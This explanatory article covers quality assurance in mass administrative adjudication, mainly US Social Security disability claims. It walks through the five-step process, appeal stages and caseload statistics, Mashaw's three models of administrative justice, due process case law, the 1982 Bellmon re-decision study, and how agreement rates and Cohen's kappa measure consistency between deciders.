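# Quality assurance and statistical auditing in mass administrative adjudication

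## How disability claims are decided in bulk

Public agencies decide millions of individual claims, judging, for example, whether an applicant is too ill to work, whether a veteran's injury came from military service, or whether a household is poor enough for support. Lawyers call this mass administrative adjudication. In quality assurance, an agency checks its own decisions. Reviewers take a sample of finished cases, decide them again or look for mistakes, compare offices and decision-makers, and report their findings to the people who made the decisions. The classic case is the American disability benefits system, which the Social Security Administration (SSA) runs with the help of the states.

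SSA pays these benefits under two programmes. Disability Insurance covers people who have worked and paid Social Security taxes for long enough. Supplemental Security Income (SSI) gives a minimum income to people with little money who are aged, blind or disabled. Working-age adults face the same medical test in both.

### One claim, from application to court

Suppose back pain has kept a 52-year-old warehouse worker with a high-school education at home for eight months. The Social Security Act defines disability as the inability to do any substantial gainful activity because of a medically determinable impairment that has lasted or is expected to last at least 12 months, or is expected to result in death. This definition excludes partial disability. A claimant's account of her pain is not enough by itself; clinical signs or test results must show a condition that could cause it.

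Staff at a local SSA office first check the non-medical parts of her claim, such as her work record or her income. They then send the file to the state disability agency, formally a disability determination service, which applies federal rules. SSA pays all the agency's costs and decides when it may hire. The Social Security Advisory Board's *Fiscal Year 2025 Annual Report* (2026) criticises this arrangement because SSA's hiring freezes slow the work. An examiner at the agency, usually with a medical consultant, collects records from her doctors, has her describe her daily activities on a form, and can pay for an examination if the records are insufficient, but normally doesn't meet her.

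The examiner then works through five steps and stops as soon as one of them settles the claim.

1. Is she working? In 2026, earnings above $1,690 a month end the claim for anyone who is not blind. She earns nothing, so the examiner goes on.
2. Is the impairment severe? It must limit basic work activities more than minimally and satisfy the 12-month rule. Eight months have passed, so the examiner has to predict the other four.
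3. Does it match SSA's published list of impairments, or equal one in severity? For a damaged spine the list calls for a compressed nerve root on a scan, matching signs on examination, and a serious physical limitation, such as a medical need for a walker. A match brings an allowance, the term for a decision to grant. Most people with back pain fall short of it, and the examiner goes on.
4. Can she still do her past work? The examiner estimates the most she can do despite her condition (her "residual functional capacity") and compares it with the jobs she held in the past five years. Warehouse lifting is beyond her.
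5. Can she do any other work that exists in significant numbers in the national economy, given her age, education and experience?

For many claimants of her age, step five depends on a single estimate of physical capacity, which SSA's tables combine with age, schooling and skill. The tables lead to a denial if the examiner finds that she can do light work, which means lifting 20 pounds occasionally and standing for most of the day, and to an allowance if she can do only sedentary work, which means lifting no more than ten pounds. The examiner infers her capacity from clinic notes, a consultant's opinion and her own account, because no scan measures it. Two careful examiners can therefore reach different conclusions.

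A claimant refused by the state agency has 60 days to appeal. Appeals follow a fixed order, described in the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Administrative Law Judges with the Highest and Lowest Allowance Rates* (2025). The first stage is reconsideration, in which someone who took no part in the original decision reviews all the original evidence and anything new the claimant has sent. In disability claims this reviewer is normally another examiner in the same state agency. For about twenty years claimants in ten states could skip reconsideration, but according to the Social Security Administration's *2026 Annual Report of the SSI Program* (2026), every appeal of an initial denial has gone through it since 2019–2020.

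If reconsideration fails, the claimant can ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge (ALJ), an SSA employee with statutory protections. SSA assigns requests to judges in rotation, oldest first. The judge decides the claim afresh, without deferring to the state agency, and is the first adjudicator who can see and question the claimant. She may bring a representative, new medical records and witnesses, and the judge may call a vocational expert to say what jobs someone with her limits could do. If the file is strong enough, the judge can allow the claim without a hearing. Judges can also dismiss requests, for instance when a claimant fails to appear or asks too late. By law, nobody at the agency may press a judge to decide a case, or a percentage of cases, in a particular way. The SSA Office of the Inspector General calls this protection qualified decisional independence.

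A claimant can ask the Appeals Council, SSA's internal review body, to review a judge's decision. The Council works mainly from the written file and looks for a legal error, an abuse of discretion, or a finding not supported by substantial evidence, meaning evidence that a reasonable person could accept as enough. It can deny the request, decide the claim itself, or remand it (send it back to a judge). The claimant can then sue in federal district court, where a judge also reviews the record for legal error and substantial evidence but does not reweigh the evidence.

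Only the claimant's side can appeal through these stages. SSA sends no lawyer to the hearing to argue against the claim, and it cannot go to court to challenge one of its own judges' decisions to allow a claim. Through own-motion review, however, its Appeals Council can take up a judge's decision without a request, normally within 60 days.

### Volumes, allowance rates and staff

The table shows case volumes at the three busiest stages in fiscal year 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025). The figures come from the Social Security Administration's *Workload and Outcome Measures FY 2025 Actuals*.

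| Stage | Received | Completed | Pending at year end | Average days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial claim | 2,105,000 | 2,361,000 | 885,000 | 226 |
| Reconsideration | 648,000 | 605,000 | 370,000 | 241 |
| Hearing | 414,000 | 395,000 | 281,000 | 284 |

A claimant who faced the average delay at each stage would have waited 751 days for a judge's decision, not counting the time she took to file her appeals.

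Both the initial and the hearing queue have grown since then, although SSA reports shorter average waits at each stage. A mid-2026 SSA update put the average hearing wait at 266 days and announced a cut of over 30 percent in the initial backlog (Social Security Administration, 2026). In October the agency claimed its best year ever, with a backlog 23 percent smaller, according to Newsroom America's *Social Security Administration Claims Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026). The two percentages differ partly because SSA changed its baseline from the 2024 peak of nearly 1.3 million claims to the lower figure at the end of that fiscal year. IBTimes UK's *Social Security Disability Backlog Grew by 58,000* compares the 853,000 initial claims pending in the June update with the 911,000 pending on 30 September 2026, which is 26,000 more than a year before. Initial decisions got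 faster, averaging 185 days, but pending hearings rose from 281,000 to 358,000. Some of that rise may be claimants moving from the initial queue to the hearing queue, since people who are refused sooner also appeal sooner.

Allowance rates differ sharply by stage. In the early 2020s state agencies granted a little under 40 percent of initial claims and roughly 15 percent of reconsiderations. Administrative law judges granted 57 percent in fiscal year 2023, according to the SSA Office of the Inspector General, which counted the 1,062 judges who each closed more than 200 cases. Rates varied widely among individual judges. Chronicle Legal's *ALJ Statistics Trends*, a private compilation of SSA's files on its judges, gives a rate of 57.6 percent across 355,317 decisions in the year to July 2026. The Appeals Council allows about 1 percent of claims outright and remands many more. Federal judges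 have recently remanded around half of their cases or more.

The high approval rate at hearings does not prove that the state agencies were wrong that often. By the time a judge sees the warehouse worker, her back may have got worse, her file has grown, and many claimants with weaker cases have given up.

The allowance rate also depends on whether dismissals are counted. Judges closed 425,438 cases in the year to July 2026, of which about 70,000 were dismissals. Dividing allowances by all closed cases lowers the rate from 57.6 to about 48 percent. The Social Security Administration also publishes rates for everyone who applied in a given year. In that series, the allowance rate is medical allowances divided by medical decisions. The award rate is awards divided by all applications no longer pending, including those refused for reasons such as too short a work record. Both rates keep changing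 for recent years as slow claims close.

Fewer people now do this work. State disability agencies employed 18,268 people at the end of fiscal year 2010 and about 13,700 at the end of 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Security Administration (SSA) Staffing Levels* (2026). SSA expects 12,561 work years (of 2,080 paid hours each) from them in 2026, down from 13,017. SSA's own staff fell from 58,409 in September 2024 to 49,683 in February 2026. Its hearings operation had 9,664 staff in 2018 and 7,148 in 2025, but SSA reorganised in 2025, and the Congressional Research Service warns that counts by office may not be comparable before and after the change. SSA had 1,251 judges in fiscal year 2023. Chronicle Legal now gives 1,000 active judges in one place and 1,194 in another, so the current number is uncertain, but both figures are below the 2023 count.

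SSA also reports output per work year, which in 2025 was 276 cases in the state agencies and 83 in hearing offices. That comes to about seven and a half paid hours for a state agency case and 25 for a hearing case. The state figure includes the work of examiners, medical consultants, clerks and supervisors, including time spent getting records from clinics.

### Why the agency has to check itself

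SSA's workload table for 2025 covers claims, days, telephone calls and output per worker, but not how many of the 2.36 million initial decisions were right. SSA gets its accuracy rates from quality assurance and publishes them separately.

Quality assurance here means an agency's own review of decisions to measure and improve them, whether or not anyone has appealed. An appeal resolves one claimant's request for a different decision. Quality reviewers examine many decisions and may correct some of them, but they mainly produce error rates, comparisons, and lessons for examiners. They look mostly for honest errors, such as a hospital record that nobody requested or a lifting limit that nothing in the file supports. Fraud investigators start from a suspicion that someone lied or took money, and look for evidence against that person. In a personnel appraisal, a supervisor judges one employee,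 with consequences for that employee's pay or job.

One review can serve several of these purposes, which makes its figures harder to interpret. The SSA Office of the Inspector General examined 24 judges with extreme allowance rates and was reassured by their "agree rates", the share of reviewed decisions in which the Appeals Council found no reason to reverse or remand. Most were above 70 percent. But the Council had reviewed only two decisions for one of these judges, and a rate from two cases can only be 0, 50 or 100 percent. Most of the Council's cases also come from claimants who asked for review, so the agree rate is weak evidence about the claims a judge allowed.

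The courts have the same blind spot, and they see far fewer cases. In recent years claimants have filed fewer than 20,000 disability suits a year, less than one for every hundred initial decisions. If the share of wrong initial decisions rose by one percentage point, about 23,600 more people a year would get the wrong answer, more than the total number of suits. Cases also reach court only after years of agency proceedings, so a court would learn of the change late, and it could not tell a general decline in accuracy from a chance run of errors.

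Those suits are not representative of the other claims either. If the examiner wrongly decided that the warehouse worker could do light work and she gave up after the denial, no judge will see her file, and the mistake will be found only if a reviewer happens to sample it. Many people do give up. A denial rate of about 60 percent implies some 1.4 million initial denials in 2025, against 648,000 requests for reconsideration. Wrongly approved claims also escape appeal, because the claimant has no reason to complain and nobody else has a right to appeal. For reasons like these, the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, urged agencies to run quality assurance programmes in 1973 and again in 2021.

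A reviewer who samples the warehouse worker's file has to decide whether it contains an error. If the examiner wrote "light" and the reviewer would have written "sedentary", that might be an error, or it might be a difference of opinion about a hard case. An agency has to settle what counts as an error before it can use a sample to estimate how many errors there are. Two further questions are whether counting errors protects claimants or public funds, and whether it improves decisions.

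## Three ideas of a just decision

Whether the examiner made an error by writing "light" depends partly on what a disability decision is for. Jerry Mashaw, a law professor at Yale, set out three answers in *Bureaucratic Justice* (1983), his study of how SSA manages disability claims. He defined administrative justice as the qualities of a decision process that give people reason to accept its decisions. He found that critics of the disability programme disagreed about what those qualities were, and he sorted their views into three models: bureaucratic rationality, professional treatment and moral judgment. *A Cultural Analysis of Administrative Justice*, by Halliday and Scott, summarises all three. Each model implies a different idea of what counts as an error and how decisions should be reviewed.

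### The back-pain claim under each model

Under bureaucratic rationality, Congress has already decided who deserves a benefit, and the agency's job is to carry out that decision accurately, consistently and cheaply. The typical adjudicator is an examiner who follows detailed rules, because personal discretion makes results vary. The warehouse worker's claim depends on whether the evidence shows she can do light work or only sedentary work. If the rules, applied to her full file, lead to "sedentary" and the examiner wrote "light", that is an error. Paying someone who can do light work is equally an error, since it also misapplies the statute. A supervisor can look for both kinds of error by having a second examiner apply the same rules to a sample of files.

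Professional treatment is modelled on medicine. A clinician tries to meet the client's needs with whatever help is available, and tries something else if the first attempt fails. For the warehouse worker, the clinician would ask what is wrong with her back, whether physiotherapy or a different job might help her return to work, and whether a benefit would support her in the meantime. The label "light" or "sedentary" would be an estimate that could change at the next appointment. Mashaw called such conclusions "as much art as science", and Halliday and Scott add that accuracy is not a governing value here. An error would be a lapse in care, such as never examining her or overlooking a treatment that most colleagues would have tried. The natural reviewers are fellow clinicians, who would look at her care over time and would not count a second doctor's different estimate as an error in itself.

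The moral judgment model comes from the courts. The warehouse worker claims a right, and a judge must decide both the facts and what she deserves. The result is just if she had a full and equal opportunity to prove her entitlement. She describes how long she can stand before the pain stops her, the judge decides whether to believe her, and she can challenge the vocational expert who lists jobs she could do. If the judge then finds her capable of light work, a reviewer's disagreement with that finding does not show an error. It would be an error to refuse to hear her witness or to rely on a report she never saw. Review fits this model when she appeals and can argue her side. An unannounced check by officials she never meets fits it poorly, especially if it could take away an allowance she won at a hearing.

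The disability programme contains parts of all three. Examiners use tables, medical consultants give opinions, and judges hold hearings. A reviewer could therefore pass the decision in the warehouse worker's case because it applied the rules accurately, while a doctor thought it careless and a lawyer thought it unfair.

### Mashaw's case for bureaucratic rationality

Mashaw found each model attractive but thought they compete. The internal logic of any one, he wrote, "tends to drive the characteristics of the others from the field". If clinicians are free to weigh each person's needs, two claimants with the same back condition will get different decisions, which defeats consistency. If tables bind the judge, the claimant's testimony can change little. An agency can mix the models, but one will usually dominate.

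Mashaw preferred the bureaucratic idea, at least as SSA practised it. He argued that it allowed "the effective pursuit of collective ends without inordinately sacrificing individualistic or democratic ideals". The passage appears in *Mashaw, Bureaucratic Justice*, a hostile review by a Social Security judge, Greenberg (1984). Mashaw's main reason was that hearings and lawsuits reach so few claims. He said lawyers who try to improve justice through them have a "sure instinct for the capillary". Most claimants get whatever the agency's routine gives them, so an agency that wants to treat them justly has to improve the routine.

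Quality assurance is the way to do that. In a 1973 report for the Administrative Conference, *Quality Assurance Systems in the Adjudication of Claims of Entitlement to Benefits*, Mashaw had called for "positive caseload management". An agency would develop standards and methods for measuring the accuracy, timeliness and fairness of its decisions, and evaluate those decisions continuously. His 1983 proposals also borrowed from the rival models. He wanted SSA to try interviewing claimants at reconsideration, paying for their representatives, and using panels drawn from several professions.

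Mashaw (1980), in *How Much of What Quality*, calculated how much checking is worth paying for. An average disability claim was then worth about $30,000 and cost less than $500 to decide. One more correct decision in every hundred would be worth $300 per claim decided, which would justify spending 60 percent more on administration.

Mashaw then rejected this calculation. A benefit moves money from taxpayers to a claimant, so a wrong payment does not waste $30,000. The harm from an error depends on how much more good the money would do for one side than for the other, which varies with the claimant. He imagined claimants on a line from perfectly healthy to gravely disabled. As disability increases, the social value of paying a benefit rises, while the harm from lost work and taxpayers' resentment falls. The legal standard should sit where the value and the harm are equal. Mistakes in either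 direction do society little harm near that point but great harm far from it, as when an agency finds an Olympic champion disabled or a woman in a coma fit for work.

Mashaw's example of the "perennial marginal case" was a 55-year-old semi-skilled man with high blood pressure and chronic lower back trouble, who closely resembles the warehouse worker. On this reasoning, reviewers should concentrate on clear errors and leave her file alone. He also expected reviews to be more worthwhile at the state agency stage than at hearings, where most cases are close. The argument's weakness is that it measures the harm of errors to society, while the warehouse worker loses her income whether or not her case was close.

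### Must like cases be decided alike?

Suppose a second warehouse worker, with the same back condition and schooling, goes to a different examiner and gets the benefit. If both claims were close, neither decision is clearly wrong, so a reviewer looking for errors will find none. Mashaw accepted that there was still a loss, which he called a "demoralization cost", because people stop trusting a system that cannot treat like cases alike. Correcting errors cannot remove this loss, but narrowing examiners' room for judgment can, and SSA's tables narrow it.

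Under a strict table, however, small differences between people lead to large differences in outcome. Mashaw wrote that a claim might depend on whether someone is 44 or 45. He did not think this a serious objection where either answer would have been acceptable, because the table then causes no mistakes. He was more concerned about the loss of individual consideration, which for many people is what makes a decision legitimate. A quota would be worse. If SSA told every judge to allow, say, 35 percent of claims, the allowance rates would match, but claimants would be competing for an insurance benefit that the law promises to each of them separately.

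Another review, *Need Like Cases Be Decided Alike* (1983), points out that if only borderline claims reach a hearing, judges applying the same criteria as the state agencies could be expected to reverse about half of the denials they see. A reversal rate of half therefore does not by itself show inconsistency. But earlier research by Mashaw and his colleagues had traced much of that rate to differences in how individual judges approached their cases. The reviewer suggests that judges formally discuss how they dispose of cases, as one way to make their approaches more alike without adding rules.

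Greenberg challenged the basic premise of the bureaucratic model. Mashaw had reasoned that since people agree about the healthy and the dead, an agency can also find the right answer for those in between if it pays for enough information. Greenberg replied that this works for a retirement claim, where an official can ask the claimant's age, then demand a birth certificate, then check the registry, removing some errors at each step. Disability allows no such series of checks, because medicine has no measure of the capacity to work. He cited studies in which trained examiners allowed roughly the same share of a sample of claims but disagreed about which claimants to allow. He also recalled a poster from his student days of a quadriplegic man who worked as a computer programmer using a stick held in his teeth, and contrasted him with people who drew benefits for anxiety or deafness.

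This objection is strong against any claim that a close case has one correct answer, but weaker against quality assurance in general. A reviewer can identify some mistakes without knowing whether the warehouse worker can really work, such as an examiner failing to request the hospital records or putting her in the wrong age group.

Greenberg also disputed the argument from numbers. By his count, SSA was receiving 320,000 hearing requests a year, more than its 800-plus judges could handle. He argued that hearings could influence cases nobody appealed if the Appeals Council published its decisions as binding precedents, but conceded that the Council could not do this with so many appeals. Ultimately, he wanted to abolish the question altogether by guaranteeing everybody work, medical care, housing and food. Other reviewers were kinder to the book. Boyer (1984), in *From Discretionary to Bureaucratic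 Justice*, expected it to become a standard reference work.

Later critics asked whether three models were enough, and Michael Adler, writing about British public services, added three more. In managerialism, managers answer for targets and performance audits. Consumerism relies on service standards and complaints, and in a market people can take their business elsewhere. Under managerialism, the warehouse worker would be one of the cases behind an average waiting time, while under consumerism she would be a dissatisfied customer with a complaint form. A market would do little for her, since no rival agency pays Social Security benefits. Adler argued that management and complaint systems also affect whether people accept decisions, so a theory that covers only the deciding itself is too narrow.

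Paul Daly replied to Adler in *Thinking about Administrative Justice*, published in Administrative Law Matters in 2019. He distinguishes between getting a decision right, putting a wrong one right, and "setting it right", which means improving how officials make decisions. Daly argues that Adler's managers and complaints mostly concern the last two, while Mashaw's models remain hard to improve on for the front-line decision. Markets are the exception, because they replace the official. Daly admits that Mashaw's models are of little use outside the front line, which is a large concession for quality assurance, since its main job is to improve future decisions. Mashaw's models help a reviewer define an error, while managerialism describes an office that counts errors and whose managers are accountable for the number.

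Halliday and Scott object instead that Mashaw left gaps because he took his models from the debates of his day. They use Robert Kagan's scheme, which classifies decision processes by how formal they are and by whether officials or the parties control them. Mashaw's models cover three of the four combinations. The fourth is negotiation, which is informal and controlled by the parties. Negotiation would be of little use in a Social Security claim, because the statute provides no partial benefit to settle on.

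In *Reimagining Administrative Justice* (2019), Margaret Doyle and Nick O'Brien object that all of these models describe one official deciding one case. Daly's *In Defence of Mashaw's Administrative Justice Models* replies that Mashaw was describing the social security decisions of the 1970s and 1980s, and that his models do not stop officials from looking for patterns across cases. American constitutional law raises the same problem, because due process cases start with one claimant but there are millions of claims behind them.

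### Does due process require quality assurance?

The Constitution forbids the government to deprive anyone of life, liberty or property without due process of law. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that officials must offer welfare recipients an evidentiary hearing before ending their benefits. New York already offered a hearing afterwards and repaid anyone who won. Its rules promised the hearing within 10 working days and a decision within 12 more, but counsel conceded that officials did not keep to those limits, according to the opinion on Open Casebook. The lower court refused to let recipients wait because they were by definition destitute, according to the extract in Constitutional Law Reporter's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (2015).

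In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a case about disability benefits, the Court decided that a hearing after the payments stopped was enough. It weighed three things: the claimant's interest, the risk of a wrong decision together with the probable value of extra safeguards, and the government's interest, including cost. The Court reasoned that disability benefits do not depend on poverty and that decisions about them rest largely on medical documents. Courts still use this three-part test.

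Some scholars read the two cases as protecting the accuracy of the whole system. Their argument has four premises.

1. Due process protects a person's interest in benefits.
2. It requires procedures mainly because procedures make decisions more accurate.
3. When an agency decides claims in bulk, individual hearings cannot secure accuracy.
4. Systematic review of decisions can.

If all four are true, agencies owe claimants systematic review.

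*Goldberg* supports treating benefits as a protected interest, but only for people who already receive them. The warehouse worker is applying for the first time, and the Supreme Court has left open whether applicants have the same protection.

The claim about accuracy has better support. Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues, in *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, call accuracy the "linchpin" of due process after *Goldberg*. *Mathews* comes closer to the system-wide reading, because the Court judged procedures by the risk of error in the general run of cases, not in rare exceptions. A safeguard that lowers the error rate across a million files would seem to do well under that test.

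Experience also supports the doubt about hearings. Ames and colleagues report that federal agencies now adjudicate more cases than all the Article III federal courts, and that many have struggled to reach an adequate level of accuracy despite court-like procedures. Marcus, Engstrom and Setzer, in *The New Due Process* (2026), find a similar failure in ordinary civil courts. State courts handle about 98 percent of American civil filings. In most cases, a bank, landlord or public agency, nearly always with a lawyer, faces a person without one. Many of these defendants cannot use the rights celebrated in *Goldberg*, even though they have them.

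Marcus and colleagues conclude that due process should require more than an opportunity to be heard. Under what they call "mediated adversarialism", judges would explain the issues and draw out the relevant facts. Courts would also monitor their own results and redesign procedures that produce errors. They take the first idea from Judge Henry Friendly and the second from Mashaw. Their best precedent is *Turner v. Rogers* (2011), about a father jailed after failing to pay child support. The Supreme Court held that he had no automatic right to a lawyer but that the state had to provide other safeguards against a mistaken finding that he could pay. This falls well short of a duty to sample and review cases. The article is about courts, but its reasoning applies fairly easily to agencies. An agency that employs examiners, keeps every file and already runs reviews is better placed than a county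 court to monitor its own errors.

The weakest premise is that systematic review improves decisions. Ames and colleagues tested it at the Board of Veterans' Appeals, where a team of expert attorneys checked a random selection of draft decisions. Those cases fared no better than the rest. The result does not show that every kind of review must fail, but on this evidence a court could hardly order agencies to adopt quality assurance without specifying a kind that works.

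Danielle Keats Citron argues in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that the *Mathews* test handles system-wide errors badly. Finding out how a benefits computer reaches its decisions has a high fixed cost, but the gain is spread over every later case that the agency gets right. A judge who weighs that cost against one claimant's benefit will usually find the safeguard too expensive. Citron would partly replace adversarial procedure with quality control where automation has made hearings ineffective.

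A more basic objection is that due process is a right of individuals. Simon, in *The Rule of Law and the Two Realms of Welfare Administration*, notes that the Court in *Goldberg* pictured individuals seeking relief for themselves, in a process separate from general administration. If SSA ran an excellent review programme and got 97 percent of its decisions right, but wrongly refused the warehouse worker, the programme's good record would be no remedy for her. If SSA reviewed nothing but decided her claim correctly, it is hard to say what she could sue for.

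One reply is that she has a right not to face a needlessly high risk of error, whatever the outcome of her own case. The law treats bias similarly, since a party can object to a biased judge without proving that a fair one would have decided differently. On this view, an individual can claim systematic review, but it does not replace her hearing, and Marcus and colleagues do not propose that it should.

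In the 1970s Mashaw argued that courts should enforce quality assurance. By 1980 he still thought judges could hear such cases, but he doubted that they were the best people to deal with them. That year he sketched an independent "super-bureau" that would monitor benefit agencies, study their methods, hear complaints about how a system worked and give binding advice on reform. The bureau could act on a pattern of errors without waiting for a claimant to sue. Mashaw later rebuilt the theory around individual dignity, in a book that Cass (1986) reviews in *Due Process in the Administrative State*. He still valued accuracy there, but as part of respect for persons, and he left much of the detailed design of procedures to legislatures and agencies.

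## Accuracy when no one knows the right answer

To mark the warehouse worker's denial as an error, a reviewer needs something to compare it with. Statisticians use "ground truth" for an independent fact that could settle the matter. Unlike the retirement claims in Greenberg's comparison, disability claims have no ground truth, partly because of how Congress defined disability and partly because the medical and vocational facts are uncertain.

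Since 1967 the statute has covered people who cannot do any kind of substantial work that exists in the national economy, regardless of whether such work exists near them, has vacancies, or would be offered to them. Nobody can observe whether a person meets this test. If the warehouse worker stays at home for ten years, she may be incapable of work, or local employers may not want a 52-year-old with a bad back. If she becomes a cashier, she may have been able to work all along, or she may have recovered since the decision. In the National Academies' *The Dynamics of Disability*, an expert committee described the decision as "inescapably involving some interpretive judgment about capacity for work".

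The category can also change while the medical facts stay the same. Until 1965, an impairment had to be of "long-continued and indefinite duration". Congress then substituted a minimum of 12 months, which made a back injury expected to heal in 18 months much more likely to qualify. Benefit plans share no common definition of disability, according to *Clinician Experiences Assessing Work Disability Related to Mental Disorders*. The National Academies also describe a dispute that better scans would not resolve, over whether addiction, or severe symptoms without clinical signs, should qualify.

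### Five meanings of accuracy

Officials and researchers use "accuracy" for at least five different things. The table applies each of them to the warehouse worker's denial.

| Meaning | What a reviewer would ask |
|---|---|
| Right outcome | Can she really do light work? |
| Legally sufficient decision | Did the examiner apply the correct rules, with enough evidence to support the finding? |
| Complete file | Did the examiner get the hospital records and the full work history? |
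| Agreement with a reviewer | Would the reviewer also deny the claim? |
| Consistency between deciders | Would other examiners, given the same file, also deny it? |

A decision can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose one credible doctor thinks a claimant can stand for most of the day and another thinks she cannot. Substantial evidence supports both a denial and an allowance. A reviewer who checks only for legal sufficiency must therefore accept either, although at most one can be right. Conversely, an examiner who never requested the hospital records may still reach the right outcome by luck.

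Published figures often combine different kinds of error. When SSA began checking state agencies' allowances before payment, it returned about 8.5 percent of the cases it reviewed in the first nine months. In some, the state agency had wrongly found the person disabled, and in others it had too little documentation to support the finding, so the percentage does not show how many people should have been refused.

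Consistency is easier to measure than accuracy, but it does not make decisions correct, since an office that denied every claim would be perfectly consistent. Rules such as SSA's tables can also produce consistency by limiting the relevant factors to a fixed set. The law review article *Accuracy and Consistency* calls a system of such rules "categorical."

Agreement with a reviewer can also miss errors because examiners and reviewers can become stricter or more lenient together. State agencies allowed about 40 percent of initial Disability Insurance claims for most of the 1970s and 33 percent in 1980. At reconsideration, the rate fell from 33 percent in 1975 to 15 percent in 1980. SSA could find no change in the rules or the applicants that explained this, and thought the likely cause was tighter management, including more explicit instructions and stronger quality control. If examiners and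 reviewers both became stricter, their agreement could have stayed high even though many people denied in 1980 would have won in 1975. The federal accuracy standard for state agencies has the same weakness because it also relies on reviewers.

### The 1982 re-decision study

Judges were allowing more claims while state agencies were allowing fewer. In 1980, Congress ordered the Social Security Administration (SSA) to start reviewing judges' decisions on its own motion and to report back. SSA's *The Bellmon Report* (1982), named after the amendment that required it, presented the results of the agency's preliminary study.

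SSA drew a random sample of about 3,600 decisions from roughly 81,000 that judges had issued between September 1980 and January 1981. It stratified the sample by programme, outcome and the judge's past allowance rate, then weighted the results to represent all the decisions. Staff sealed each judge's decision in an envelope, and two groups decided the claims again without knowing what the judge had done.

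In SSA's Office of Assessment, examiners working with physicians applied the detailed manual that binds state agencies, while the Appeals Council applied the standards that bind judges. The Council decided each case afresh rather than only checking whether the evidence could support the judge's decision. It had too few staff to review the whole sample, so it took 2,183 cases, including almost every case in which the Office of Assessment had disagreed with the judge and about a sixth of the rest. Because the cases were mixed, Council members could not infer the earlier decisions. Neither group met the claimants, and the new decisions did not affect anyone's benefits.

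The judges had allowed 64 percent of the claims. The Appeals Council allowed 48 percent, and the Office of Assessment allowed 13 percent.

Different rules explain part of the gap. Judges could allow a claim because the claimant was unable to do even sedentary work, because severe pain combined with a significant impairment prevented work, or because a mild mental disorder combined with a physical one prevented it. Allowances on these grounds made up 28 percent of the judges' decisions and 16 percent of the Council's, but less than half a percent of the Office of Assessment's. Under the state manual, pain had no separate category, and anyone too impaired for sedentary work should already have met or equaled a listed impairment. The Office of Assessment also dismissed 39 percent of claims at the second step for lack of a severe impairment, compared with 11 percent for the judges.

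The Appeals Council and the judges had the same rules but still disagreed often. The Council denied 37 percent of the claims that judges had allowed and allowed 21 percent of the claims they had denied. Even when both allowed a claim, their reasons often differed. When judges allowed claims under the list of impairments, the Council allowed only 41 percent on that same basis.

SSA also divided the judges into three groups by allowance rate.

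| Judges' past allowance rate | Claims the judges allowed | Same claims, allowed by the Council | Judges' allowances the Council accepted | Judges' denials the Council accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (up to 55%) | 50% | 47% | 70% | 76% |
| Medium (56–70%) | 65% | 51% | 68% | 81% |
| High (71% and over) | 81% | 46% | 52% | 83% |

The Council allowed about half of the claims from each group, which suggests that the high-allowance judges had not simply received stronger cases. SSA concluded that their allowances were more often "incorrect" and focused its continuing review on those judges.

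Much of this result follows from arithmetic. If the Council would allow only 46 percent of claims and a group of judges allows 81 percent, the Council can accept at most 57 percent of that group's allowances, and it accepted 52 percent. High-allowance judges looked worst at protecting public money, but they were the least likely to turn away someone the Council considered disabled. They had refused only about 7 percent of such claimants, compared with about 25 percent for low-allowance judges.

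All of this assumes that the Council was right. The Social Security Administration used the Office of Assessment's decisions as the standard for applying the state rules correctly, and the Council's decisions as the standard for the judges' rules. It chose them for their official roles, with no outside evidence that either group judged capacity for work better. If the Council gave too little weight to pain, for example, the judges who weighed it properly would appear to make the most mistakes.

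The study also could not settle which set of rules was right. The state manual lacked the force of law, while judges followed the statute, regulations and rulings and paid some attention to court decisions. Whether severe pain should justify a benefit under the Act is a legal question. SSA responded by planning a single set of standards for everyone, based on those for the state agencies. That might make decisions more alike, but it would not show that 13 percent was closer to the truth than 64 percent.

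Two further experiments used about 1,000 of the cases. In the first, 48 judges decided the claims from files without the claimants' testimony or any remarks on their appearance, and the allowance rate fell from 63 to 46 percent. In the second, another 48 judges received files that also lacked everything added after reconsideration, and they allowed 31 percent. Removing new medical evidence, which was present in about three-quarters of the cases, accounted for the second drop. When the Office of Assessment's examiners saw the additional evidence, their allowance rate rose only from 12 to 15 percent.

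The first drop, of 17 points, is about the same size as the 16-point gap between the judges and the Council, so hearing the claimant in person may explain a good part of that gap, although the Council's files included a recording of the hearing. SSA suggested that a judge who meets a claimant can see how impaired she is, but may also feel sympathy for her. Seeing the impairment would make the decision more accurate, but sympathy might not. SSA also warned that the judges in the experiment knew nobody's income depended on their answers. The results are somewhat reassuring for the fifth of cases where nobody had added evidence. Both panels had the same papers for these, and their allowance rates, 36 and 40 percent, differed by no more than chance would explain.

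### What agreement can and cannot measure

The simplest statistic for comparing two deciders is the agreement rate, the share of cases in which they reach the same decision. Some agreement happens by luck. Two people who each allowed half of all claims by tossing a coin would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

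Chance agreement is how often the two deciders would agree if each kept the same allowance rate but chose which cases to allow independently of the other. Kappa is 1 when they always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance.

Suppose every claim did have a correct answer, half of all claimants were entitled, and two examiners were each right 85 percent of the time, with errors equally likely in both directions. If their errors are independent, both are right in 72.25 percent of cases (0.85 × 0.85) and both are wrong in 2.25 percent (0.15 × 0.15), so they agree in 74.5 percent. Each allows half the claims, so chance agreement is 50 percent and kappa is 0.49.

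If both examiners trained under the same supervisor and make exactly the same mistakes, they agree every time and kappa is 1, but they are still wrong in 15 percent of cases. An intermediate case is more realistic. If a missing hospital record causes both to err in 10 percent of cases, and their other errors are independent, they agree about 91 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.81. Accuracy is 85 percent in all three situations, but a manager who saw only the agreement figures would think the third pair was much more accurate than the first.

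Kappa also depends on how common entitlement is. If only a tenth of claimants were entitled, the examiners with independent errors would still be right 85 percent of the time and would still agree in 74.5 percent of cases. But each would allow 22 percent of claims, which would raise chance agreement and lower kappa to about 0.26. A low kappa in an office that denies most claims may not mean that its examiners are less accurate.

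The 1982 percentages imply the following values.

| Deciders | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Judges and Appeals Council | 69% | 0.38 |
| Appeals Council and Office of Assessment | 59% | 0.15 |
| Judges and Office of Assessment | 46% | 0.11 |

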